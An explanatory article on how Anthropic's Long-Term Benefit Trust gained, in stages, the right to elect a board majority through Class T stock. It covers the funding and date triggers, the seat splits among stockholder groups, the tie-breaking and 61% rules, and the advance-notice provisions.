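# How Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the right to elect a board majority in stages

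## Anthropic's board, the trust and its special stock

Anthropic, an American artificial intelligence company founded in 2021, develops the Claude family of models. It is a for-profit corporation with outside investors, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to elect most of its directors. The trust is a body of up to five people with no financial stake in the company, and it holds this right through a class of stock that only it owns. Anthropic created the stock in 2023. At first the trust could fill only a minority of the board's seats, and it gained the right to fill a majority later. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October in preparation for selling shares to the public, states that the directors elected through this stock "together will constitute a majority" of the board.

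### Who elects a board

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation. Under Section 141 of the state's corporation law, the board directs a company's business and affairs unless the company's charter, the founding document it files with the state, provides otherwise. The directors select and oversee the chief executive, and the executives hire everyone else. The board can vote when more than half of all the directors are present, and a motion passes if more than half of those present support it, unless the charter or bylaws require more. When all members of a five-person board attend, three can pass any ordinary motion, including one to replace the chief executive.

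Stockholders elect the directors who manage the company. By default directors serve one-year terms, as the Delaware Court of Chancery explained in *Roven v. Cotter*, though a company may stagger the terms over several years. The holders of a majority of the shares can ordinarily remove a director early, with or without a reason. Stockholders can also sue directors who fail in their duties, and companies often pay directors partly in stock, which gives them a financial interest in the share price. Anthropic pointed out when it announced the trust that only stockholders have the rights to elect, remove and sue directors. Directors are therefore accountable to stockholders, even if they believe they also have obligations to customers or the public.

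In a start-up, founders and employees mostly hold common stock. Investors usually buy preferred stock, which carries financial privileges, such as an earlier claim on the money if somebody buys the company, and sometimes special voting rights. They buy it in successive funding rounds, which by custom are called Series A, Series B and so on.

Section 141 allows a charter to give any class or series of stock the right to elect one or more directors, and start-ups use this to divide board seats among their stockholders. In *Klaassen v. Allegro*, a Delaware case, the company had a seven-seat board. The Series A preferred holders elected three directors, the common holders elected one, and all the stockholders voting together elected the other three. A charter can also let one class elect a majority. The company in *Insituform of North America v. Chandler* had two classes of common stock with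 identical rights, except that the Class B holders elected two-thirds of the board.

When a company's charter gives a class of stock the right to elect its own director, Section 141 lets only the holders of that class remove the director without cause. Anthropic based the trust's power on this rule, which allows whoever owns the class to elect and remove its director even if every other investor objects.

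### What the public benefit corporation left open

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, an unusual type of for-profit company that Delaware introduced in 2013. Directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider other people's interests only to the extent that this serves the stockholders' financial interests, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in the charter.

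Anthropic's charter commits the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Willison (2026), a blogger who read copies of the charter that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state, found that the earliest, from 2021, referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". The later copies, up to 2024, all use the "long-term benefit" wording.

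The duty to balance is mandatory on paper, but hardly anyone can enforce it. The statute gives outsiders no claim on the directors, even outsiders whom the company's conduct harms. A director satisfies the duty with any decision that is informed, free of personal interest and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. Only stockholders can go to court over the balance, and while a company's shares are unlisted they must together own at least 2% of them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, puts Anthropic's valuation in its May 2026 funding round at $965 billion. At that price, 2% of the company came to roughly $19 billion. (At a listed company a holding worth $2 million is enough, if that is less than 2%.)

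Anthropic's announcement described the public benefit form as giving directors "legal latitude" to weigh the public interest, without making them answerable to the public or giving them any incentive to act on its behalf. Anthropic said it wanted to close this gap. "Latitude" slightly understates the directors' obligation, since the statute uses the word "shall". In practice the difference is small, because only stockholders can sue directors for balancing interests badly or vote them out.

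The reasoning behind this concerned externalities, the costs and benefits that a transaction imposes on people who never agreed to it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company directly, but the general public cannot, so the usual rules of corporate governance serve the public worse as a business's external effects grow. Anthropic expected the external effects of AI to be unprecedentedly large, including national security risks, economic disruption and great gains in health, and thought that law and social norms had not caught up.

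Anthropic argued that profit and public benefit usually support each other, and it did not expect the trust to interfere in ordinary commercial strategy. The trust was meant for the rarer cases when the two conflict. For example, a new model might be ready, with a competitor close behind, when the company must decide whether to spend time testing for catastrophic risks and securing the model against state-backed hackers. Directors who answer only to investors have a reason to release the model quickly.

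Anthropic's remedy was to add an owner without changing the rules of corporate accountability. If only stockholders can elect and remove directors, a company that wants its directors to answer to a wider interest can issue stock to someone who represents that interest and doesn't profit when the share price rises. Anthropic called this owner "a different kind of stockholder".

### The trust and its trustees

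The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which pursues a stated aim rather than looking after property for particular people. Delaware is a convenient place to set one up because the Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020) section recognises a trust for any declared purpose that is not impossible to attain, even if the purpose is not charitable and no identifiable person stands to benefit. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue trustees who misbehave. A purpose trust has no such beneficiaries, so its terms can appoint somebody to enforce it.

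*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, gives the fullest early description of how the trust works. All three helped draft the trust and wrote as Anthropic's outside counsel, so their account is well informed but also friendly to the company. They explain that the trust's purpose mirrors the company's. Trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic combines profit with its public mission and the interests of the people it affects, so they cannot treat safety as the only consideration.

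The company can enforce the Trust Agreement, the contract that governs the trust internally, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention no one who can enforce it on the public's behalf. To that extent, the trust has the same problem that Anthropic saw in the public benefit corporation, because the people able to hold the trustees to their purpose are again the company and its investors.

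The trust has five voting trustees. A sixth, administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution, has narrow duties that keep the arrangement under Delaware's courts and law. Voting trustees serve for one year at a time, so that their colleagues must reconsider each of them often. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a search that lasted a year:

- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a research institute
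- Kanika Bahl, chief executive of the charity Evidence Action
- Neil Buddy Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety
- Zach Robinson, interim chief executive of the charity Effective Ventures US

After that the trustees were to choose their own successors. They must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive but make the final decision themselves. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that the trust had appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and that trustees hold no equity in the company. By that October, Shah was the only one of the five original trustees left. Kahn lists the other trustees as Bernanke, Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat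 had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

Trustees who meet only occasionally could easily know too little to judge a board. A separate agreement with Anthropic lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse some requests, including those that would expose confidential customer information or impose a burden far greater than the benefit to the trust.

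For three years, outsiders had to rely on summaries for most of this. In early October 2026, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) was still urging the company to publish the Trust Agreement in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Anthropic published it on 26 October as an exhibit to its registration statement. Rijo (2026) catalogued it with the other exhibits in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

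### Class T stock

The trust holds Class T common stock, which lets it elect and remove certain directors. Class T stock carries no vote on other matters that come before stockholders generally, such as the election of the remaining directors.

Class T stock was designed to have almost no value as an investment. In 2023, Morley and colleagues described its financial claim as very small, because the shares were few and their economic rights limited. According to the 2026 registration statement, Class T has no economic rights at all. With most stock, the people who elect the directors also gain or lose money from what the directors do, but Class T carries votes with little or no financial stake.

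The number of shares the trust holds doesn't affect its power to elect directors, because Class T elects its directors as a class and the trust owns the whole class. The trust used to hold 1,000 shares, and according to loops, a charter amendment in September 2026 merged them into one.

The stock also entitles the trust to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the lawyers' account describes a veto, though Theo Francis of the *Wall Street Journal* wrote in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) that the trust can block important decisions. The notice gives the trustees time to raise an objection with the company or with the directors they have elected. The weight of an objection therefore depends on how many directors the trust has elected.

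### From committee to trust

Anthropic wrote an earlier version of the trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the investment documents for its Series A round in 2021, soon after the company was founded. Its first outside investors therefore knew when they bought their shares that such a body was planned. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time to look for candidates and rework the legal structure.

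John Morley, a professor at Yale Law School, helped Anthropic design the trust, along with David Berger, Amy Simmerman and other lawyers from the firm Wilson Sonsini, and Noah Feldman and Seth Berman of Harvard Law School and the consultancy Ethical Compass Advisors. Part of their job was to "red team" the structure by looking for ways an opponent could get around it. Anthropic called the trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others. To allow for mistakes, the design lets a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

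The new structure took legal effect when the Series C funding round closed in 2023 and Anthropic amended its charter to create the Class T stock. The same amendment gave the Series C and later investors a board seat of their own. Anthropic publicly described the arrangement that September and named the five trustees. The trust would elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and finally three. Each step was due once a set time had passed or the company had raised a set amount of money.

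## The time and funding triggers

Anthropic promised in its September 2023 announcement that the trust would elect a majority of the board "within 4 years". Neither Anthropic nor Morley and colleagues gave the dates or funding amounts that would trigger each step, so outsiders could not work out when the second and third seats would come. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Stein-Perlman granted that the trust might give the company strong independent accountability once the milestones were passed, but objected that Anthropic had not specified them.

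At the end of May 2024, TIME reported the dates of the second and third steps, citing Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, and a copy of the company's incorporation documents. Stein-Perlman then described the charter in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024).

### The rule for the majority

The charter's name for the day on which the trust becomes entitled to elect a majority is the Final Phase-In Date. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's second post copied out the definition. The Final Phase-In Date is the earlier of two dates: the close of business on 24 May 2027, and the date eight months after the board determines that the company has "achieved $6 billion in Total Funds Raised". As a formula:

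F = min(24 May 2027, D + 8 months)

F is the Final Phase-In Date, D is the day the board makes its determination, and "min" means the earlier of the two dates in the brackets. If the board never makes a determination, F is 24 May 2027. A determination on 10 January 2025, for example, would have given the trust its majority on 10 September 2025. A determination on 24 September 2026 would have given it on 24 May 2027, so after that day no amount of money could have changed the date.

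The fixed date guaranteed that the trust would gain the right to elect a board majority even if Anthropic raised little money, and it required no board vote. If the terms had used the later of the two triggers instead of the earlier, slow fundraising could have postponed that right indefinitely.

The deadline of 24 May 2027 seems to come from the investment round that created the trust. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024), a profile from a firm that tracks private companies' share prices, lists the Series C announcement as 24 May 2023, exactly four years earlier. People who had only Anthropic's public statement could easily put the deadline too late. In 2026, a commenter on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* thought the promise ran until September 2027, evidently counting from the announcement of the trust.

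Anthropic's announcement does not mention the eight-month lag. The lag gave everyone involved notice of the handover, and it gave the trustees time to look for another director before they were entitled to elect one. It also left the existing majority in charge of the new money during that time. Notice.co dates a further $4 billion investment by Amazon to 22 November 2024, the same month in which, by TIME's account, the trust became entitled to its third seat. The directors presumably negotiated most of that deal while the trust could elect no more than two of them.

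"Total Funds Raised" is harder to pin down because the capital letters mark it as a term that the charter defines separately, and neither Stein-Perlman nor the commenters reproduce that definition. The word "total" suggests a running sum since the company's founding rather than the size of any one round. It is still unclear whether a promise of money counts before the investor pays, or whether a loan that later converts into shares counts when the company receives the cash. These questions mattered because a few very large investments made up most of Anthropic's total and Amazon paid in instalments.

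The waiting period starts when the directors decide that the company has reached $6 billion in funding, which may be later than the day the money arrives. In early 2024 the trust had not yet elected any directors, so other stockholders had chosen all the directors who had to make this decision.

### When Anthropic passed $6 billion

Notice.co compiled a list of Anthropic's funding rounds in December 2024. With a running total added, it looks like this:

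| Round | Announced | Amount ($ million) | Running total ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Series A | 31 May 2021 | 124.6 | 124.6 |
| Series B | 29 April 2022 | 981.5 | 1,106.1 |
| Series C | 24 May 2023 | 446.3 | 1,552.4 |
| Series D | 28 March 2024 | 5,544.4 | 7,096.8 |
| Amazon investment | 22 November 2024 | 4,000.0 | 11,096.8 |

On these figures, Anthropic passed $6 billion during the Series D round, but most of the amounts are upper limits because Notice.co assumed that investors had bought every share authorised in each class. For 2022, the year of the Series B, the commenter who copied out the charter's definition found a much lower figure of $580 million. Using that figure, the total was about $1.15 billion before the Series D and $6.7 billion after it. This is still above $6 billion, but the Series D amount is itself an upper limit.

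Adding up the payments is safer. The same commenter's list, compiled from a web search, has $124 million in 2021, $580 million in 2022, $450 million in May 2023 and $100 million from two Asian telecoms companies that August. Amazon then paid $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024. These payments total about $5.25 billion, which is below the threshold, but the list has no separate entry for Google.

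TIME reported that Amazon and Google had together invested about $6 billion by May 2024. Amazon's share was $4 billion, which leaves about $2 billion for Google. The list may already include some of Google's money, since Google took part in the May 2023 round.

Amazon's second instalment, in March 2024, took the total Anthropic had raised past $6 billion, provided Google had by then paid at least $750 million on top of its share of the May 2023 round. If Google had already paid its full $2 billion, and all of it was on top of that share, Anthropic had raised about $4.5 billion before Amazon's payment and $7.25 billion after it. If the $2 billion instead included the whole of the May 2023 round, the totals were roughly $4.05 billion and $6.8 billion.

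If the board made its determination in the month that Amazon paid, the formula gives:

F = min(24 May 2027, March 2024 + 8 months) = November 2024

This matches the month TIME reported. The funding trigger therefore brought the trust's majority forward by about two and a half years, from four years after the Series C round to about eighteen months after it.

The agreement also offers evidence about what qualifies as funds raised under the charter. Amazon's first instalment, in September 2023, was part of a $4 billion investment. If the full $4 billion had counted immediately, along with Google's money, the total could have passed $6 billion that autumn, and the trust would have been entitled to its majority by the summer of 2024. The November date suggests that money counted only when Anthropic received it, although the board may instead have been slow to make its determination.

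### The first two seats

The trust gained the right to its first seat in 2023, as the Series A documents had planned. Stein-Perlman quotes a 2023 Vox article saying that the trust would elect a fifth director that autumn. This leaves open whether the right arose as soon as Anthropic issued the Class T stock or on a set date a few months later. The difference matters little, because Anthropic did not announce the trust's first director until May 2024.

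The second seat followed in July 2024, according to TIME. Stein-Perlman found that, from that month, the charter also required Anthropic to give the trust five calendar days to intervene before selling or transferring stock that carried half or more of the total votes.

Neither TIME nor Stein-Perlman gives the exact conditions for the first and second seats, and the commenter quoted only the definition of the final date. But TIME connected both the July and the November steps with fundraising milestones that Anthropic had already passed, so the second seat probably had its own funding trigger. Two guesses fit the dates. The charter may have set a lower sum with the same eight-month lag, in which case the board would have made that determination in November 2023, when Anthropic had raised between $2.5 billion and $4.5 billion. Or it may have used the same $6 billion with a lag of about four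 months.

### How firm the 2024 dates are

TIME's article is the best evidence for the July and November 2024 dates, though it appeared before both. For the trust to gain its majority in November, the board must have made its determination in March, two months before the article came out. Only the eight-month wait remained, so the article did not rely on a forecast of how much money Anthropic would raise. As general counsel, Israel was well placed to know whether the board had acted.

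Stein-Perlman gives the same two months but describes them as something "we already knew", so the post is not an independent check. The November date also could not have come from the charter alone, because without the day of the board's determination, the charter's formula gives no date earlier than May 2027.

Later comments agree but add little evidence. The commenter who copied out the definition reasoned that, because Anthropic had raised more than $6 billion, the trust probably had its majority. This ignores the lag, but a reply confirmed that the final date fell in November 2024. Another commenter, writing in 2026, believed that a seat had passed from the common stockholders to the trust that month and gave a page reference, but did not recall "a clean source".

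It is almost certain that the trust became entitled to a majority in November 2024, because the charter's wording, the funding record and the general counsel's account in TIME all agree. The July 2024 date for the earlier step is a little less certain. It comes from the same article, but nobody can check it against the payments without the formula. TIME gives no day for either step. If the board acted on the date Notice.co lists for the Series D announcement, the right to a majority dates from 28 November.

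These dates show only when the trust became entitled to elect directors. Anthropic did not announce that trust-appointed directors made up a majority of the board until April 2026, about seventeen months later.

### What the link to fundraising did

Tying the handover to money meant that the faster Anthropic grew, the sooner its other stockholders lost the right to elect a majority. In May 2023, $6 billion must have looked a long way off. Notice.co's figures put the money raised by then at $1.55 billion at most, and the valuation of the whole company at $4 billion. At the pace of its first two years, Anthropic would have needed almost six more to reach the threshold, and the fixed date in 2027 would have applied. It took about ten months. (This assumes that the $6 billion figure was in the charter from the start, which the matching date of 24 May makes likely but does not prove.)

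Each investment brought the handover closer, so an investor who wanted to keep the trust from electing a board majority had a reason to hold money back. But most of the money came from Amazon and Google, which, Israel told TIME, did not own voting shares and could not elect directors. Their investments were largely why the voting stockholders lost their majority of the seats early.

Fundraising is a crude measure of when a company needs more oversight. Training the most capable models is expensive, so the money an AI company raises gives some indication of the scale of what it is building. But a company that paid for its research out of revenue, or found a much cheaper way to train, could build equally powerful models without getting closer to the funding trigger. Only the fixed date would then move control to the trust. Anthropic was not in that position in 2023, when Notice.co estimates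 its annual recurring revenue was $150 million, a small fraction of what it raised from investors.

### Whether the board could have delayed the handover

Anthropic could have delayed the handover of board seats by raising less money, but that would have badly hurt its efforts to keep pace with OpenAI and Google. Daniel Colson, executive director of the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit research group, told TIME that keeping up "at the frontier" was Anthropic's overriding priority. He expected that the company might have to accept unwelcome terms from a large technology company to raise the money. The board could hardly have turned away billions of dollars to keep control of one more seat.

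The directors could more easily have delayed the handover by putting off the determination. The definition sets no deadline for it, and each month of delay would have postponed the handover by a month, until 24 May 2027 at the latest. If the directors had made the determination in December 2024 instead of March, the trust would not have gained its majority until August 2025.

A long delay would have been hard to hide or defend. The largest investments were public, and the trustees could ask the company for its funding figures under their information agreement. The trust might have sued as a stockholder, and a court might well have objected to directors who ignored an obvious total to keep their own side's majority. A shorter delay is easier to imagine, because a board could in good faith take several weeks to decide whether a pledge or an unconverted loan counted towards the $6 billion. There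 is no sign that Anthropic's directors delayed even this long, since the date of the handover implies that they made their determination in the same month as Amazon's payment.

The directors could not change the schedule on their own either. According to Morley and colleagues, any amendment that could materially alter the trust's rights needed the consent of the trustees or a supermajority of the stockholders. Until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority, they could agree on a change with the directors alone. After that, they needed the stockholders' agreement instead. A board that wanted to delay the schedule in 2024 therefore had to persuade either the trustees, who would lose by the delay, or a supermajority of the stockholders.

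Stein-Perlman looked for a way round this. The charter's rules on the composition of the board, including the definition of the Final Phase-In Date, are in Article VIII, while most of the protections for Class T stock are in Article IV. Stein-Perlman at first thought that Anthropic could disempower the trust by amending Article VIII, then concluded that a clause in Article IV prevented it. This is not a settled legal reading, as Stein-Perlman acknowledged lacking the background needed to spot a hidden loophole and remained confused about how that clause fitted with the rest of the document.

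### Later versions of the charter

Anthropic has amended its charter several times since it created the trust. Stein-Perlman had the past versions as well as the one in force in 2024, and mentions no change to the triggers. This is only weak evidence that they stayed the same, because the post does not compare the versions line by line. Under the 2024 text, the majorities that stockholders needed to override the trust increased on the first anniversary of the Final Phase-In Date, so any change to that date would also have moved the increase.

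Anthropic's charter, as amended in September 2026, provides for seven board seats by loops's count, and the trust elects four of them. The trust therefore kept its majority when the board grew. The post gives no date or funding condition for those four seats, and the Final Phase-In Date had passed almost two years before the amendment. In its October 2026 registration statement, Anthropic measured the trust's majority against the "authorized members" of the board, a count that includes empty seats.

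## The seats kept by common and preferred holders

Before the trust gained its later seats, Anthropic's other stockholders elected the rest of the board. Holders of voting common stock, mainly founders and employees, appear to have filled most of those seats at first. A group of investors with preferred stock filled one.

### Which class elected which seats

According to Stein-Perlman's post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the 2024 charter gave the two seats outside the trust's majority to the "Electing Preferred Holders" and "the holders of record of the Voting Common Stock". From November 2024, then, each group had one seat.

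The earlier splits are less certain because Morley and colleagues give only the trust's share of the seats. The charter amendment that created the Class T stock also created one new seat for investors. If the preferred holders had one seat throughout and the common holders had all the others not elected by the trust, the common holders elected three directors at first, two from July 2024 and one from November. This fits the 2026 commenter's belief that the trust's third seat came from the common stockholders.

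The board later grew to seven seats. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, dates the trust's right to elect four directors to February 2026. By that October, loops found, the common holders elected two directors and the preferred holders one. The trust and the common holders had therefore each gained one seat, while the trust's share of the board fell from 60% to 57%.

| Period | Trust | Preferred holders | Common holders | Who could carry a vote if every director attended |
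| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn 2023 to July 2024 | 1 | 1 | 3 (inferred) | The common holders' directors alone |
| July to November 2024 | 2 | 1 | 2 (inferred) | Any two of the three groups |
| November 2024 to February 2026 | 3 | 1 | 1 | The trust's directors alone |
| February to November 2026 | 4 | 1 | 2 | The trust's directors alone |

The table shows the seats each group was entitled to fill. The trust left some of its seats empty for long periods, so the board that met often differed from the one shown.

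The figure of three common seats in 2023 is the least certain. A charter can let all voting stockholders elect a director together, as in *Klaassen v. Allegro*, and one of Anthropic's seats might have worked that way. The common holders would then have elected two directors on their own, and their control of a third would have depended on their share of all the votes. The last row is more certain, but loops read a September 2026 version of the charter, and the split between common and preferred seats could have been different in February.

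On these figures, the trust's second and third seats both came from the common holders. The investors kept their single seat at every stage.

### The investors' seat

Anthropic said in 2023 that the Series C and later investors received this seat so that the board would continue to hear investors' views directly. The seat guaranteed them representation after the trust gained its majority, but only one vote.

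It is less clear which investors could vote for this director. Anthropic's description excludes Series A and Series B investors, whereas loops describes the voters simply as the voting preferred stockholders. The charter does not settle the question because a separate Voting Agreement, a contract among stockholders, defines "Electing Preferred Director." That agreement was still private when loops wrote.

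If Anthropic's wording was exact, its earliest backers had no part in choosing the investors' director. According to a commenter on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, those backers included Jaan Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research in 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues in 2022.

Stein-Perlman found that Series C included both voting and non-voting shares, but could not determine from public information which investors held each kind.

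Amazon and Google, the two largest corporate investors, held non-voting stock, so neither could help elect the preferred director. Before the public offering, the charter called one non-voting class Non-Voting Preferred Stock. The offering documents call non-voting shares Class N common stock. According to Anthropic, Class N holders are mainly "strategic business partners", and their shares have the same rights as ordinary Class A shares except on voting and conversion.

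Amazon and Google could not vote these Class N shares on general matters, but the shares generally become voting Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated third party. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% of the company and Google's at 13.4% after the November 2026 offering, not counting the extra shares that the underwriters could buy. Together, these nonvoting stakes make up 28% of the company.

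Large investors can influence a company without electing its directors. Anthropic depended on Amazon and Google for computing power as well as money, and contracts gave both companies rights that their shares did not. Zinner points out that such rights do not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The rights also would not have changed the count in a board vote.

### The common holders' seats

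The charter's phrase "Voting Common Stock" suggests that some common stock also carried no vote. Stein-Perlman did not know who held the voting kind, but the election results give some indication. In October 2026 the two common seats belonged to two founders, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president.

The chief executive, Dario Amodei, can also vote shares owned by others. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies among the exhibits to the registration statement. A proxy authorises someone to vote another owner's shares, and the owner cannot simply withdraw an irrevocable one. These two let Amodei vote the Anthropic stock of two charities, which keep the financial benefit of their shares.

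The common seats therefore represented the company's management more than outside investors. If the trust had disagreed with "the stockholders" in its first year, it would most likely have been disagreeing with the founders.

### Who could carry a board vote

With all five directors present, an ordinary motion needed three votes. The table of seats assumes that directors elected by the same group vote together. They don't have to, because every director owes duties to the company as a whole and may disagree with the stockholders who elected them. But the count shows what each group's directors could achieve if the groups disagreed.

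Until July 2024, the three common directors could pass any ordinary motion. The trust's director and the preferred director could argue against it and ask for information, but even together they could be outvoted three to two. For most of this time the trust had no director, so the common holders' majority was three to one.

The position changed with the trust's second seat. The trust and the common holders could each elect two directors, and the preferred holders could elect one:

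- trust and preferred: 2 + 1 = 3
- common and preferred: 1 + 2 = 3
- trust and common: 2 + 2 = 4

No group had a majority alone, but any two together did, so the preferred director's one vote was as useful in forming a majority as another group's two. If the trust's directors and the founders had disagreed about releasing a model, for example, the preferred director would have cast the deciding vote.

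This arrangement lasted only about four months. In November 2024 the trust became entitled to three of the five seats, enough to outvote the other two groups combined. On the seven-seat board it had four seats, the minimum for a majority.

Even when the trust's directors held a majority on the board, the common holders and the preferred holders could each still elect and remove their own directors. If the trust's directors had dismissed the chief executive, the common holders could have kept that person on the board as an ordinary director.

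The trust's majority was also narrow, at three votes to two on a full board. If one of its directors had been absent, the two sides would have been tied. If two had been absent, the remaining three could still have held a valid meeting, and the preferred and common directors could have outvoted the trust's one.

Another doubt is whether the Voting Agreement limits the trust's choice of directors. Stockholders in a start-up often use such a contract to promise to vote for particular candidates. The September 2026 charter suggests that the trust was expected to join Anthropic's agreement, because it exempts "the entry into the Voting Agreement" from the rules on transferring Class T stock. According to loops, the agreement might have bound the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post had asked much the same question in 2024. Neither had seen the agreement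 or had evidence of such a promise.

### The chief executive's tie-breaking vote

Each Anthropic director normally has one vote. In the March 2025 version of the charter, however, the chief executive had an additional vote on any tied motion, but only if they were also a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. This rule was still in the charter in September 2026, as loops found.

A board with an odd number of members can tie only if someone is absent or abstains, or if a seat is empty. In October 2026, one of the trust's four seats was vacant, which left three directors from the trust and three from the other stockholders. If the two sides had disagreed, the chief executive, whom the common holders had elected, would have had the deciding vote. The trust needed to fill all four seats to have the majority the charter provided for, and loops urged it to fill the vacancy.

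The same tie-breaking rule would have favoured the common holders in the months when no group had a majority. If the trust's two directors had opposed the two common directors and the preferred director had abstained, the vote would have been tied, and the chief executive, if one of the common directors, would have decided it for the common side. The trust's directors would have needed the preferred director's vote to win. This assumes that the rule was already in the charter in 2024, which is likely but not certain.

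The exception for conflicts of interest matters most when the board considers dismissing the chief executive. Because the chief executive has a personal interest in that decision, he or she could not use the additional vote but would keep the ordinary one. If six directors were present and split three to three, a motion to dismiss would fail for lack of a majority.

The result could depend on whether the chief executive stayed for the vote. If the chief executive left the meeting, three votes out of five would be enough. If the chief executive stayed but abstained, three votes out of six would not be enough, because the usual rule requires a majority of the directors present. Boards often ask a director with a conflict to leave for such discussions, though the tie-breaking clause does not require it.

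### The 61% rule

Between September 2023 and March 2025, Anthropic added a clause to the charter that could make a bare board majority insufficient for matters listed in the Investors' Rights Agreement, a contract between the company and its investors. On these matters, the board might need the vote of the preferred director or of "at least 61% of the then serving directors". The clause applied for as long as the preferred holders were entitled to elect a director.

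The number of votes needed is the smallest whole number that is at least 0.61 times the number of serving directors:

| Directors serving | 61% of that number | Votes needed without the preferred director |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2.44 | 3 |
| 5 | 3.05 | 4 |
| 6 | 3.66 | 4 |
| 7 | 4.27 | 5 |

The trust's three directors are 60% of the five-member board, just short of the clause's 61% threshold. A 60% threshold would have let them act alone, so the choice of 61% looks deliberate, although it may not have been aimed at the trust. In the first months of 2024, the common holders had three of the five seats, and the 61% threshold would have stopped them from acting alone too.

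The amendment's date would help show which majority the investors had in mind, but the available copies only place it within an eighteen-month period. Stein-Perlman's account of the 2024 charter does not mention the clause, which is weak evidence that it was added later, when the trust's majority was already expected.

The trust's three directors needed only one more vote to satisfy the rule, since four out of five is 80%. Either the preferred director or the common director could supply it. To block a listed action that all the trust's directors supported, the investors and the founders needed both the preferred and common directors to oppose it.

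The chief executive's additional vote could not have met the required threshold. It would have produced three votes out of five (60%) on a board of four split two to two, and four out of seven (57%) on a board of six split three to three. Directors could not have lowered the number of votes needed by staying away, because the clause counted all the directors then serving.

One reader who ordered the March 2025 charter from the state concluded that the trust's three directors could not take some actions alone, plausibly including dismissing the chief executive. That would have been a serious limit, since a board influences a company most directly by choosing its chief executive. The reader found this "somewhat concerning" and moderately lowered an earlier estimate of the trust's formal power, but was still more worried about the trustees' expertise in AI safety and how closely they engaged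 with the company.

The reader also warned that the document was hard to interpret and that important considerations might be missing. The largest gap was the list of matters requiring the special vote, which was in the Investors' Rights Agreement. The charter stated only that the vote "may be required". Start-ups' agreements with investors commonly require an investor director's approval before the company borrows heavily, does business with its own insiders or replaces senior executives, so the reader's guess about the chief executive was reasonable but unconfirmed. If dismissing the chief executive was not on Anthropic's list, three votes out of five were enough.

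By September 2026, Anthropic's charter no longer required the preferred director or 61% of the board to approve listed matters, according to a comparison with earlier versions by loops. It is not clear when Anthropic removed the requirement, or whether it still applied when the board had seven seats. If it did, the trust's four directors would have needed a fifth vote on those matters.

The rule can't have affected the trust much, because a 61% threshold only matters to a group that already has more than half of the votes. The trust's directors did not form a majority until April 2026, and they lost it the next month when one of them resigned. Before and after those few weeks, they needed someone else's vote to pass even an ordinary motion. The rule might still have discouraged the trust from planning on a majority it could use freely.

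Anthropic published an investors' rights agreement with its registration statement in October 2026, as Rijo's list of exhibits shows. That agreement may not contain the list that applied in March 2025, because the company had removed the related clause from its charter by then.

The September 2026 charter left the preferred director one special role, in the issue of new shares. A simple majority of the board could issue stock that the charter had already authorised, but anti-dilution provisions could apply if the preferred director did not approve certain issues, such as shares for a new employee option plan. Such provisions usually let preferred stock convert into more common stock when a company sells new shares at a low price, so that the investors lose less of their percentage. The preferred director could not prevent the issue but could make it more expensive for the other stockholders.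 Otherwise loops found no special powers for this director in the charter, though the investors' agreement probably contained some.

### Advance notice to the trust

Anthropic called the trust's rights to advance notice "protective provisions". In start-up financing, that phrase usually refers to veto rights, which require a company to get the consent of a class of stockholders before it acts.

The notice went to the trustees, who do not sit on the board. This was particularly important before May 2024, when the trust had no director to report what the board was considering. The trustees could not vote to stop the company.

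According to loops's reading of the September 2026 charter, two of the actions that require notice are transferring a sufficiently capable AI model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The right to elect directors might not be enough to stop a model transfer, because executives could agree to give a model to another company without asking for a board vote. By the time the trust's directors found out, the recipient might already have a copy. Advance notice would give those directors a chance to call for a vote.

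The rule on share transfers, which took effect in July 2024, required five calendar days' notice when Anthropic sold or transferred half or more of the votes. A buyer of that much stock might be able to choose the common or preferred directors, and would hold much of the large stockholder majority needed to override the trust.

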